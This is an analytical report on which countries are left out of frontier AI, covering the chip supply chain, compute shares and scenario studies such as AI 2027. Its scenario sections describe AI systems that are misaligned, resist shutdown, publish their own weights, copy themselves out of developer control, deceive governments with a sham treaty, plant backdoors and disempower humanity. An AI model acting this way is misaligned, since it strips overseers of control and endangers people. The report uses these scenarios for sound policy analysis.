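# Middle Powers and Transformative AI: Which Countries Are Left Out, and Where Australia Stands

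## Middle powers and the layers of the AI supply chain

A middle power is a state that ranks below the great powers but has enough economic, military or diplomatic weight to influence international affairs. Canada and Australia are the usual examples. Writers on artificial intelligence use the term more narrowly, because companies in only two countries, the United States and China, train the most capable AI systems. In this sense, a middle power cannot compete with these two leading powers in building such systems, but it has enough wealth, industry or diplomatic weight to influence how people use and govern them.

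How much this matters depends on how capable AI becomes. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some writers think the first state to have it could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all other states. Others doubt both the timing and the scale of the change. Companies are nonetheless spending heavily. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026), a US think tank, expects the biggest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters this year, about 2 percent of US GDP, and puts worldwide spending on data centres at almost $1 trillion.

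### How writers on AI define a middle power

Scholars of diplomacy have never agreed on which countries are middle powers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) lists the criteria these scholars tend to use: material and military capability, regional influence, conduct in multilateral institutions, and whether a state's own diplomats call it a middle power. In AI policy, the writer Anton Leicht applied the term to the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues think wealth is the wrong criterion. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties on AI providers in their sample, and Brazil and Chile are legislating ahead of several G7 members.

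Schwab and colleagues define an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but whose market, regional influence or regulatory activity gives it some leverage over how companies deploy models and what developers must demonstrate. A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at a given time. Because that is hard to test, they use the threshold in California's Senate Bill 53, which is more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations in training. By outside estimates, no developer headquartered in any of their twenty jurisdictions had trained a model with that much computation by 30 July 2026. France and Canada come closest to being exceptions because Mistral AI and Cohere train and release general-purpose models, but both companies fall below the threshold.

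Chatham House, the London think tank, defines middle powers more loosely in its work on AI sovereignty, as countries that cannot compete with the United States and China in the AI race but still aim to influence the development, deployment and governance of AI. Dozens of governments have published a national AI strategy, and under this definition a small state could qualify by ambition alone. Schwab and colleagues require actual influence. Their first criterion is also easier to check, but a single event can change a country's status. One large training run by Mistral would take France out of the category, whereas under Chatham House's definition France could reasonably stay in it, since one run does not make a country a competitor to the United States and China.

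Neither definition is based on what a country supplies to the AI industry. The twenty jurisdictions include Peru and Switzerland, but they include the Netherlands only as part of the European Union, even though a Dutch company makes machines needed to produce every advanced chip. That gap is acceptable in a study of legislation, but an account of which countries have a place in AI has to start from the supply chain.

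### From raw materials to a running model

The AI supply chain begins with silicon and with rare earth elements, minerals used in semiconductors and other electronics. China has about 90 percent of the world's capacity to refine rare earths, according to *The Great AI Game* (Späth 2026), an analysis from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, so even ore from other countries mostly passes through Chinese plants. The United States and the European Union are looking for alternatives with Australia, Canada and others. Japanese firms are strong in the materials for the next stage, silicon wafers and the light-sensitive chemicals that chipmakers spread on them. The unsigned *AI Supply Chain Physical Flow Visualization* lists Shin-Etsu, SUMCO and JSR among these firms, but its market shares are too poorly documented to repeat.

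Chip design is mainly American. Nvidia's chips provide over 60 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, and Google and Amazon supply much of the remainder with their own designs, according to *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's annual AI Index. China's Huawei has a small but growing share. Nvidia sends its designs to a foundry, a factory that makes chips to order. The foundry needs lithography machines, which use light to print circuits onto wafers. ASML in the Netherlands is the only commercial maker of the most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light. Japanese and American companies sell much of the other equipment.

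Nearly everyone depends on one company in Taiwan for fabrication. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI, and its first American plants began operating only recently. Späth puts TSMC's share of the most advanced chips at 92 percent, but that figure relies on sources from 2021 and 2024, so it is better read as "nearly all" than as a current measurement.

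A fast processor is of little use if data reach it slowly, so manufacturers stack memory chips and mount them beside it. South Korea leads in making this stacked memory, called high-bandwidth memory, through SK Hynix and Samsung. *Artificial Intelligence and Geopolitics* (Switaj and Ping, 2025) puts the country's share of the whole memory market at around 60 percent. High-bandwidth memory is a narrower product with even fewer makers, and its scarcity is a major constraint on Chinese chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models and hardware, estimates Nvidia's usable supply in 2026 at 73 times Huawei's. The last manufacturing step is packaging, which joins processor and memory into one unit and is also centred in Taiwan.

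The finished units go into data centres, where they provide compute, the processing capacity for training and running AI. In training, the chips adjust a model's weights, which are billions or trillions of numbers, until its outputs are good. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. Anyone with the weights and enough compute can run the model. Developers of open-weight models let anyone download the weights, while developers of closed models keep them and sell access over the internet. To train a frontier model, a single company must control an enormous amount of compute. Inference can happen wherever there are chips, and Späth cites a forecast that it will overtake training as the main source of demand for data centres by 2030.

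Several of these steps are chokepoints, meaning that few suppliers can perform them and customers cannot quickly find a replacement. A chokepoint gives governments something to withhold, usually through export controls, which are legal limits on sending goods, software or technical knowledge to foreign countries or persons. Countries depend on each other for these steps, but unevenly. ASML's machines contain American components, so the US government has been able to press the Dutch government over sales to China, but it has no comparable leverage over China's rare earths.

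AI sovereignty is a state's control over the AI systems it relies on. Späth defines it strictly, as autonomous control of every layer. By that definition, no state other than the United States and China can realistically have it, and the rest can only choose between forms of "managed dependency". Chatham House considers full self-sufficiency impossible even for those two, but it sets a lower standard for sovereign AI, the ability to influence, develop and deploy AI in line with national interests. Much of the disagreement over whether middle powers can be sovereign depends on which standard a government has promised to meet.

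### Models and compute by country

Model counts usually come from a database of "notable" models that Epoch AI curates by hand. Models qualify through state-of-the-art results, historical importance or heavy citation, and many are far from the frontier. Stanford HAI uses the database to count 50 models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. Its web summary of the same chapter gives 59 for the United States and 35 for China without explaining the difference, though the ratio is nearly the same.

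Stanford HAI reports that all the major regions released fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024. Comparing different editions of the AI Index is a poor way to measure such changes, because Epoch AI keeps adding older models to its database, which can change the counts for past years.

Countries other than the United States and China have almost no presence at the AI frontier. Schwab and colleagues found no developer above their threshold in twenty jurisdictions, several of them among the world's richest. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* weights the same database by estimated training compute instead of counting models, and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all of that compute. South Korea's five models are a real achievement, but counting every model equally overstates their significance.

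Compute follows a similar pattern, with a much larger American lead. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated the American share of all AI compute since 2022 at 72 percent and the Chinese share at about 10 percent, including the chips China makes itself. All other countries together had about 18 percent. The estimate draws on customs records, and smuggling makes China's share less certain. Epoch AI separately estimates that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's compute through 2025. It also found a similar split in the performance of large chip clusters in May 2025, with about three-quarters in the United States and 15 percent in China. Germany, Japan and France, once leaders in supercomputing, had marginal roles.

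These shares describe where chips are located, but ownership is even more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that five American hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. They are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. A data centre in Europe or Asia may well belong to one of them.

### Why training happens in so few places

Capital is the most obvious cause. Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, is one of the largest AI sites in operation. SpaceXAI owns its chips, and Anthropic also uses it. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates the site's capital cost at $35.8 billion so far, rising to $58.0 billion in early 2027. The table compares both figures with the International Monetary Fund's estimates of national output for 2026.

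| Country | Annual output | Colossus 2 now, as a share of output | Colossus 2 in early 2027, as a share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | $2,111 billion | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| Netherlands | $1,424 billion | 2.5% | 4.1% |
| Kenya | $151 billion | 24% | 38% |

A site at today's Colossus 2 price would cost Australia about six days of national output, the Netherlands nine days, and Kenya twelve weeks. A rich middle power could therefore pay for one, but it could not keep up with American spending. If Australia spent 2 percent of its output on AI computing every year, the proportion that Carnegie gives for the American companies, it could buy roughly one such site a year, while the American companies' $670 billion would buy nearly nineteen. A single site would also soon fall behind, since the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according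 to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Even the hyperscalers' capital spending is on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the second half of 2026.

Money also buys less compute without the best chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia provides the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips for $6.4 billion and 170 megawatts. Colossus 2 provides the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s for $35.8 billion and 946 megawatts. Per unit of compute, the Chinese site costs about two and a half times as much to build and needs about two and a half times the power. A middle power that avoided American chips would face similar increases in cost and power use, while one that wanted to buy them would need both an allocation from Nvidia and permission from the US government.

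AI data centers also need large amounts of electricity. San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. By November 2026, three American sites each had more than that available for their computing hardware alone, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. The largest, at New Carlisle in Indiana, had about 1,037 megawatts. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a project on Europe's prospects in AI, puts the whole continent at around 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026, most of it in the Nordic countries. New Carlisle and Colossus 2 together have about as much. Epoch AI's estimate for a given site may be off by a factor of 1.4 or more, but the comparison with Europe holds even with that margin of error. How quickly a site can get power also matters. Colossus 2's builders installed gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly because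 approval was faster there.

A country needs more than talent to produce notable AI models. Stanford HAI reports that the United States has the most AI researchers and developers, that Switzerland and Singapore have the most per head, and that the number moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017. Yet Switzerland produced no notable models in 2025, and Europe's two came from France and Britain. Training large models also takes compute, which companies control. Industry produced over 90 percent of the year's notable models, and OpenAI, Google and Alibaba accounted for 42 of the 95.

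Not everyone expects this concentration to last. A second Chatham House paper distinguishes three races, to reach the frontier, to spread AI through the economy and to find applications for it, and argues that smaller countries are better placed in the last two. Defence spending could help their AI companies grow, and a collapse in the valuations of American firms could shift attention to cheaper open models. Späth argues along similar lines, on the grounds that open models have tended to catch up with the frontier within months. But valuations have not collapsed. Chatham House found investors growing sceptical when hyperscalers spent over $300 billion in 2025, and Carnegie's figure for the biggest American companies in 2026 is more than twice that. The argument better supports caring less about the frontier than predicting that more countries will reach it.

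### Three kinds of exclusion

A country may be called "left out" of AI because it does not build frontier models, because it supplies nothing the builders need, or because it lacks access to finished models and a say in decisions about them. A country can be left out in one of these senses but not another. The Netherlands builds no frontier models, but everyone who does relies on Dutch machines. China trains some of the most capable models in the world, but American export controls keep it from buying the best chips.

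Exclusion from building is the most common kind, and on the evidence above it applies to every country but two. How much harm it does depends on the other two kinds of exclusion. Access parity means being able to use the best models at the same time and on the same terms as users in the United States. A country that has it may lose little by not training its own models, just as most countries fly aircraft they do not make. Neither an alliance nor a data centre guarantees access parity. Australia belongs to the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, but the right to share intelligence does not include a right to use a company's model. A country that hosts a data centre may provide land and power for chips that serve customers elsewhere. Open weights give some protection, because a developer cannot recall a model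 that others have already downloaded, but it can decline to publish the next one.

Middle powers can get access to AI models more easily than they can influence developers' decisions about them. Schwab and colleagues describe middle powers as governing models from companies that each country "cannot license or tax". Only 22 percent of the provisions they mapped are in binding law, and they found no jurisdiction outside the European Union that legally requires developers to evaluate their models. A government in this position can regulate the bank or hospital that uses a model, but it has little say over what the developer trains, what the developer tests for, or whether the model is released.

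The table sorts states by their role in the chain. Some have more than one role, such as South Korea, which both supplies memory and trains models. States with no role can still have influence. Schwab and colleagues class Kenya and Nigeria as AI middle powers because of their rule-making.

| Role | What the state has | Examples | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading power | Frontier developers and large amounts of compute | United States, China | Self-sufficiency; in China's case, free access to the best chips and chipmaking machines |
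| Supplier | A step in chipmaking that others cannot quickly replace | Taiwan, Netherlands, South Korea, Japan | A frontier developer |
| Host | Land and electricity for large data centres | United Arab Emirates, Norway, Australia | A frontier developer and, often, ownership of the chips on its soil |
| Model builder | Developers that train general-purpose models below the frontier | France, Canada, South Korea | Compute on the scale of the leading powers |
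| None of these roles | At most, a market and a voice in rule-making | Kenya, Nigeria | A frontier developer, a chokepoint and any assurance of access |

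## How the AI 2027 scenario treats countries other than the United States and China

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how AI companies might reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published it in April 2025. The scenario centres on two invented companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China, each representing whichever developer leads in its country.

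In February 2027 China steals the weights of OpenBrain's model Agent-2. OpenBrain's later models take over most of its research, and by autumn its staff have evidence that the newest, Agent-4, is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend. DeepCent is two months behind. A committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, and the scenario has a different ending for each choice.

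In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4, which designs a successor that serves Agent-4's goals. The American and Chinese systems negotiate a sham peace treaty to share power, and in 2030 their joint successor kills humanity with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down, takes over its American rivals' compute with the government's help, and builds a superintelligence that obeys the committee. This system makes a deal with its misaligned Chinese counterpart that leaves the United States in the stronger position.

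### Other states in the story

Taiwan appears first, in mid-2026, when Chinese officials discuss blockading or invading the island to cancel the American advantage in chips. They are still discussing it in August 2027, when Taiwan's TSMC makes more than 80 percent of American AI chips. Neither Taiwan's government nor TSMC makes a decision of its own in the scenario.

Russia also tries to steal Agent-2 but fails because its spies started too late and infiltrated the wrong places. They regularly obtain OpenBrain's research ideas, though Russia has no major AI project that could use them.

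Around May 2027 in the scenario, neither Britain nor the European Union is told about OpenBrain's best models, which the company now keeps for its own research. OpenBrain has promised to share its models with Britain's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, before deploying them, but it counts only external release as deployment. The EU is uninformed because OpenBrain has not released those models there. New security clearance rules also push some non-American staff out of the company.

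In August the White House gives the Five Eyes allies, including Australia, some useful information and limited access to isolated copies of Agent-3, because it wants their goodwill in case of a conflict with China. OpenBrain has Agent-4 a month later. When a whistleblower leaks the evidence against Agent-4 in October, the allies realise that Washington has been placating them with obsolete models. European leaders accuse the United States of creating a rogue AI and hold summits to demand a pause. India, Israel, Russia and China join them, but the summits have no visible effect. In the ending where the committee slows down, it does so because of public pressure and its members' fears about Agent-4.

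The race ending adds little about other countries, which watch the American and Chinese arms build-up in horror and, in late 2029, host some of the new zones for robot factories. The slowdown ending covers them in more detail. In February 2028 Russia hints at countermeasures, some European leaders call for an independent AI effort but lack the capability for one, and the Middle East, Africa and South America see that they are becoming irrelevant. The committee considers whether its AI should serve all humans or only Americans, but mostly avoids answering. Foreign aid and a basic income later end poverty in developing countries. By about 2030 AI-assisted coups have toppled the Chinese government and some others, and countries join a world government with United Nations branding and "obvious US control".

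### Why a small lead grows

AI 2027 attributes all this to AI speeding up AI research, an effect it measures with a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that a week of work with AI yields as much algorithmic progress as a week and a half without it. The multiplier excludes growth in compute, which accounts for about half of AI progress by the scenario's estimate. OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027, 10 by June and about 50 by September.

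In August 2027 OpenBrain's multiplier is 25 and DeepCent's is 10, so in one month OpenBrain does what would ordinarily be 25 months of algorithmic research and DeepCent does 10. The gap between them grows by 15 months of ordinary research. A developer in a third country whose multiplier was still 1.5 would fall a further 23.5 months behind OpenBrain in the same month.

A high multiplier requires a strong model and enough compute to test its ideas. China has stolen Agent-2 but still moves at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it is short of compute. Most other countries have neither a strong model nor enough compute.

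The leading developer has two reasons to keep its best models secret. Anyone who steals the weights also gains the research speedup they provide, and serving outside customers uses chips that could go to research. Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), a supplement to the scenario, projects that the leading company will cut the share of its compute serving outside users from 33 percent in 2024 to 13 percent in late 2027. Over the same period, the share for synthetic training data, experiments and automated research rises from 25 to 63 percent. Foreign governments that rely on released models therefore see less of what the company can do. The AI Futures Project's summary of the scenario notes that the public is already months behind the capabilities inside AI companies, and that a lag of a few months will mean a huge gap once AI does the research.

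*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes a similar argument about what it calls an "intelligence recursion". In its example, an owner runs 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed. Even if overall progress became only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. The paper argues that the first state to do this could keep its advantage for years, or indefinitely.

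Faster research alone would not secure an indefinite lead, because it also reaches diminishing returns sooner, as Kokotajlo and colleagues accept. If research at the ordinary pace would hit a limit in five to ten years, research 100 times faster would hit it in 18 to 37 days. Slower countries could then start to close the gap, unless the leader had already turned its advantage into weapons, factories or political control, as it has in both of the scenario's endings.

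### The rest of the world's compute

In August 2027 of the scenario, American companies have 70 percent of the world's AI compute and China has 10 percent. That leaves 20 percent for everyone else, which is twice China's share and as much as OpenBrain has. Yet no country other than the United States and China has an AI project in the story. Dean's supplement suggests one reason by distinguishing the owners of chips from their users.

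| | Scenario text, August 2027 | Dean: owned, end of 2027 | Dean: used, end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 70% | 87% | 76% |
| China | 10% | 8% (four largest firms) | 13% |
| Everyone else | 20% | 5% | 11% |

On Dean's figures, the rest of the world both owns and uses less compute than China. Its 5 percent ownership share overstates how much of that compute it uses itself, because Dean assumes that Chinese customers used about half of the rest of the world's chips in 2024, many of them in Malaysia and Singapore. If that still holds in 2027, only 2.5 of the 11 percentage points of compute that other countries use come from chips owned outside the United States and China. They rent the rest, more than three-quarters, from the leading powers, mostly from American firms.

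The 20 percent figure is closer to the share of chips located in these countries, which Epoch AI put at about 18 percent in October 2026. Ownership matters more than location if a government wants to cut others off. Europe 2031, which starts from Dean's forecast, argues that a continent with a meaningful share of the world's compute is harder to deprive of AI models.

Pooling would further reduce the share of computing power that the other countries could use. In the slowdown ending, the US government can bring together only 50 of the country's 70 percentage points, because the rest is in small clusters or runs critical services. At the same rate, the other countries' 20 percent would yield about 14, still more than China has in total, but their 5 percent would yield less than 4. These countries would also have to agree among themselves and take most of the chips from private owners. *Trends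 in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts companies' share of AI supercomputing capacity at 80 percent in 2025, up from 40 percent in 2019.

Dean expects the world's stock of compute to grow from the equivalent of 8.5 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2024 to 100 million at the end of 2027. The share owned outside the United States and China would fall, but the amount would grow more than sixfold, from under 0.8 million to 5 million. A country with these chips could run far more AI than it can today and still be excluded from building the best systems.

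Later data support some of these projections. Dean expected the equivalent of 18 million H100s by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million by then, with about 16 million running. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million, under a quarter of the total. Dean expects their share to reach 43 percent by the end of 2027, so much of the concentration he forecasts has yet to happen. His figure for China may be too high. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies held just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, although the estimate leaves out some chips.

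### What follows from the premise and what the authors chose

Some of the exclusion follows directly from the speed of AI research. By February 2028, AI has sped up OpenBrain's research 200-fold, so a European project starting then could not realistically catch up. This speed also explains why Russia fails to profit from stolen ideas and why OpenBrain is reluctant to release its best models.

In the scenario, Britain is uninformed because its agreement with OpenBrain does not cover internal use of models. If it had, British testers would have seen Agent-2 in early 2027. OpenBrain has good reason to resist such a clause once the race is close, but Britain could have asked for it earlier.

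Taiwan's passivity is harder to explain from the premise. Dean expects factories to produce 60 of the 100 million H100-equivalents in 2027, so the American lead depends on continued deliveries during the story's decisive months. He also gives South Korea's SK Hynix about 60 percent of the market for high-bandwidth memory. Either supplier could at least threaten to stop shipping, although Taiwan relies on American protection and might not dare. A stoppage would not end the race, because the leading company, OpenBrain, already averages 7 million H100-equivalents in the first quarter of 2027. But that is only about half the 15 million Dean projects for the fourth quarter, and lack of compute is the main limit on OpenBrain's research, so the shortfall would slow that research.

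Participants in the October summits include China and European governments, which between them control chokepoints in the supply of rare earths and chipmaking machines. AI 2027 gives them nothing to do except demand a pause. The short timeline partly justifies this, because withholding machines affects the supply of chips only after a long delay, and the committee votes that same month. A government that wanted to use this leverage would have to act well before 2027.

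### The 2026 follow-up

The AI Futures Project's later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), keeps the 2027 dates and the rapid AI research but changes some other assumptions. OpenBrain now has two American rivals only a month behind it, and Agent-4 resists being shut down. Smaller changes include a more competent US government.

In November 2027 Agent-4 publishes its own weights, so any government with enough compute can run it. It also writes to the leaders of several dozen countries, offering to help them stand up to the United States. Washington threatens to restrict trade with any country that hosts Agent-4 and to expel its diplomats. It also sets aside 15 percent of American AI compute for a Sovereign Compute Fund. If the United States still has 70 percent of the world's compute, the fund holds 10.5 percent of the world total, about as much as China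 has in the original scenario.

Countries that accept the offer can use and adapt the best American model on their share of the fund. In return, they let US auditors inspect their large data centres for copies of Agent-4. The offer includes no promise of later models, so recipients could be cut off, as foreign users of two Anthropic models were in June 2026. The closest allies also get seats on the American oversight committee, with votes on a few high-stakes decisions, such as any that might give the United States a decisive strategic advantage. These allies are the Five Eyes countries, which include Australia, as well as Japan, South Korea, Germany, France and Israel. Taiwan and the Netherlands are not on the list.

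More than a dozen countries, including Brazil, India, Pakistan, Russia and Iran, refuse and start to use Agent-4. Iran uses drones to attack an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates. The crisis ends when the United States and China sign an arms-control treaty with the few other countries that have enough compute to endanger a pause.

AI research is just as fast in the follow-up as in *AI 2027*, but other governments gain influence once they have a second supplier. This suggests that OpenBrain's monopoly was a major reason they were excluded in the original. The follow-up also expects close competition to bring powerful models to market sooner, since companies need revenue and investment. That would weaken the case for secrecy.

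It is still a poor model for a middle power. The second supplier is a hostile AI that manipulates its hosts and plants backdoors in their military software, and most of these countries again end up under a US-led world government. The author tried an ending in which a treaty protected the interests of many nations but dropped it after running into problems, unsure whether they were real or a failure of imagination. Kokotajlo finds the upheaval and the treaty a little too fast and too optimistic, but takes them seriously because similar things often happen in the group's tabletop exercises.

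### Deterrence between superpowers

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a policy proposal, predicts that rivals will stop a bid for AI dominance before it succeeds. It was written by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. The proposal calls this idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that fears a rival's project would begin with espionage and covert sabotage, and could escalate to open cyberattacks or, as a last resort, missile strikes on data centres.

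Hendrycks and colleagues describe a standoff between superpowers, but if sabotaging AI projects is as easy as they believe, a capable middle power could also threaten it and would then have something close to a veto. Sabotage is less effective in *AI 2027*, where American cyberattacks on DeepCent do no serious damage at first and later slow it by 25 to 40 percent. A middle power with weaker cyber forces would probably achieve less, and would risk retaliation from a much stronger state.

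Hendrycks and colleagues give all countries the role of keeping advanced AI from terrorists and small pariah states. Sellers would need a licence for each advanced chip, and officials would check that the chip stayed at its licensed location. Chips could also require regular authorisation from their supplier and shut down if they crossed a forbidden border. These measures target smugglers, but a law-abiding country that bought such chips would depend on a foreign supplier for permission to keep running them.

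This paper too treats Taiwan as a risk to reduce, in this case by making advanced chips at home. It briefly mentions an international project, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, that would give other states a share in development, but describes it as attracting less interest from policymakers than a national project.

### The authors' caveats and dates

Kokotajlo and colleagues admit that much of *AI 2027* is guesswork. They consider the forecast up to the end of 2026 better grounded than the rest, because it mostly extends existing trends in compute, algorithms and test scores. They recommend neither of the scenario's two endings, and think the slowdown ending relies on optimistic assumptions about aligning AI. They also invite readers to write alternatives.

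According to the follow-up, 2027 was the single year the team thought most likely for superhuman AI when *AI 2027* came out, but their median forecast was later. In early 2026 the team still considered 2027 a leading possibility. The follow-up keeps the original dates so that readers can compare the two stories. Its author expects much the same dynamics if the events happen in 2030 or 2035, because the outcome depends more on how fast AI improves once it does its own research than on the year this starts.

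The starting date also matters for other countries because each extra year gives them time to build data centres or negotiate access. The speed of the change determines whether they can still react once it is under way. In the scenario, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at every task in about a year, and AI 2027 describes a pace up to five times slower or faster as plausible. If the change took five years, there would be time to build a large data centre or for a supplier's embargo to take effect, but if it took ten weeks, there would barely be time to convene a summit.

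## Scenario studies written from the middle powers' side

The AI Futures Project wrote about other countries mainly where they were relevant to the contest between the United States and China. Some researchers have started from the countries outside that contest. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (Amadori, Alfour and colleagues, 2025) reaches the bleakest conclusion, that in a race to superintelligence the security of middle powers depends entirely on things they do not control. Scenario writers in Brussels and Ottawa consider a wider range of futures, including some in which AI develops slowly enough for other governments to matter.

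### A model of the race

Amadori and colleagues assume that no international agreement prevents dangerous AI development, and they focus on the case where AI has automated the main bottlenecks in AI research. They argue that every strategically important capability then depends on one factor, how good a country's strongest AI is at AI research. Because the best AI also improves fastest, they expect the leader's advantage only to grow, much as OpenBrain's does in *AI 2027*. They also assume that a state can turn this advantage into overwhelming military power. They think fast progress is easier to forecast than most of international politics because this one factor outweighs the rest.

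Under these assumptions, each leading power tries to get there first, with heavy state investment and state-level security, whether or not private companies do the work. Amadori and colleagues see three possible outcomes. One state may win and permanently dominate all others. Humans may lose control of the AI and go extinct or be permanently disempowered. Or a state that is falling behind may attack the leader's AI programme while it still can, starting a war between major powers.

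The likely outcome depends partly on how much the rivals can see of each other's programmes. If progress is predictable, or the leader fails to hide its programme, the laggard will at some point realise that it is about to lose for good. In this model, visibility can therefore provoke an attack when no agreement is in place, even though arms-control negotiators usually want each side to see what the other is doing. Hendrycks and colleagues start from the same fear but are more hopeful, because they expect the threat of sabotage to restrain the leader.

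The leading powers might not race at all. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to show that under certain conditions a state's self-interest favours a moratorium on superintelligence. To illustrate with invented values, suppose a state values winning at 1, a shared pause at 0.5 and a loss of control at −4. If it were sure to beat its rivals but had a probability *p* of losing control of its AI, racing would be worth (1 − *p*) − 4*p*, or 1 − 5*p*, which is less than the value of a pause once *p* exceeds 10 percent. The state would still need a way to verify that its rivals had paused too, and its leaders would have to believe the risk was that high.

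### Why the model gives middle powers no deterrent

Amadori and colleagues consider two groups of middle powers that might seem able to stop the race alone. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay AI programmes by withholding supplies, but the leading powers would probably build their own supply chains within "a handful of years".

That estimate fits poorly with the rest of the model. If AI research accelerates as sharply as the model assumes, the race could be over within a few years, and an embargo of even two years might change who wins. Chips already in data centres would reduce the embargo's effect, and a capable enough AI could help its owner build factories faster. Even so, the argument shows only that a supplier's leverage is temporary, which is a reason to use it early.

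Some middle powers, such as Britain and France, have nuclear weapons. Amadori and colleagues think that nuclear threats against AI development would be "hazy and terminal". An invasion is easy to recognise, but nobody can say exactly which training run brings superintelligence too close. A government would also have no smaller steps to take, so it would have to choose between doing nothing and starting a nuclear war that its own country might not survive. A rival could reasonably doubt that it would choose war.

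### The Vassal's Wager

A middle power that can neither compete nor deter may ally itself with one leading power and hope that it wins. Amadori and colleagues call this the Vassal's Wager. For it to pay off, four things must happen:

1. The patron achieves overwhelming AI capabilities before any rival does.
2. The patron keeps control of its AI systems.
3. The patron avoids a devastating war with its rivals.
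4. After winning, the patron respects its ally's sovereignty, even though the ally would have no recourse if it did not.

The wager would have even odds if each condition had a probability of about 84 percent, given that the earlier ones had come true. At 70 percent each, the chance of success would be 24 percent.

However, a neutral country would face most of these risks too. War or a loss of control would still affect it, and it would depend on the goodwill of whichever state won. An ally also bets on one particular winner, hoping for better treatment. The poor odds are therefore a stronger argument against the race than against the alliance. Amadori and colleagues draw that conclusion themselves in *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, which proposes a treaty.

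Chatham House describes a similar choice with lower stakes. A middle power commits fully to one leading power's AI ecosystem in exchange for guaranteed access, preferential treatment, security and lower costs. It avoids the expense of developing a speciality in the supply chain or building alliances with other middle powers. If the leading power breaks its promises, the middle power can still switch to the other ecosystem, though this may be expensive. Switching is impossible in the Vassal's Wager because the winner's lead is permanent.

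The word "vassal" also appears in *Plausible tomorrow 3*, a scenario from the Dutch international relations institute Clingendael. In this scenario, the European Union becomes subordinate because it failed to invest in AI infrastructure, education and manufacturing. Foreign systems now control its critical infrastructure and public functions. Timely investment could reduce that kind of dependence more easily than it could overcome another state's decisive strategic advantage.

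Amadori and colleagues also consider the case where AI stops improving before it can automate AI research. They find this case harder to forecast because no single factor dominates it, but they do not think it is safe. Weaker AI could still undermine nuclear deterrence, concentrate power in very few hands as automation causes mass unemployment, or manipulate voters and public debate in democracies on a large scale. If foreign companies automate much of a middle power's economy, its government also loses diplomatic leverage.

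### Five futures for Europe

In July 2025, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, published *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a set of five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios differ in how fast AI progresses and how many developers are at the frontier. The companies are invented, as in *AI 2027*, but Europe has a larger role than it does there.

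| Scenario | Course of events | Europe's part |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | AI runs short of good training data and American investment dries up | Invests while others retreat, and one member state's leading company almost catches up. In one ending, criminals misuse open models and the EU creates a cyber police force |
| Big AI | Three American companies take about 85% of the market for advanced AI | Builds large computing sites but stays 12–18 months behind. In one ending, the companies threaten to leave and the EU weakens its data rules |
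| Diplomacy | A model copies itself out of its developer's control, and governments begin to cooperate | Commits 35% of the capacity of its new computing sites to safety research. In one ending, it joins a treaty that licenses advanced AI and shares the revenue |
| Arms Race | The United States and China run secret military AI projects | Objects to new American export controls but backs down when Washington threatens to withdraw AI products. In one ending, it monitors a truce and becomes a third AI power |
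| Take-off | AI automates AI research and surpasses human experts | Stops trying to build its own leading models, adopts Chinese open ones and moves closer to Beijing |

Europe depends on American products in both the Big AI and Arms Race scenarios. This lets American companies in Big AI, and the US government in Arms Race, put pressure on Europe by threatening to withdraw them. Europe is vulnerable in Big AI even though its computing sites match the largest American data centres, because its models still lag and the American companies also have the users, the data and the distribution through phones, cloud services and office software.

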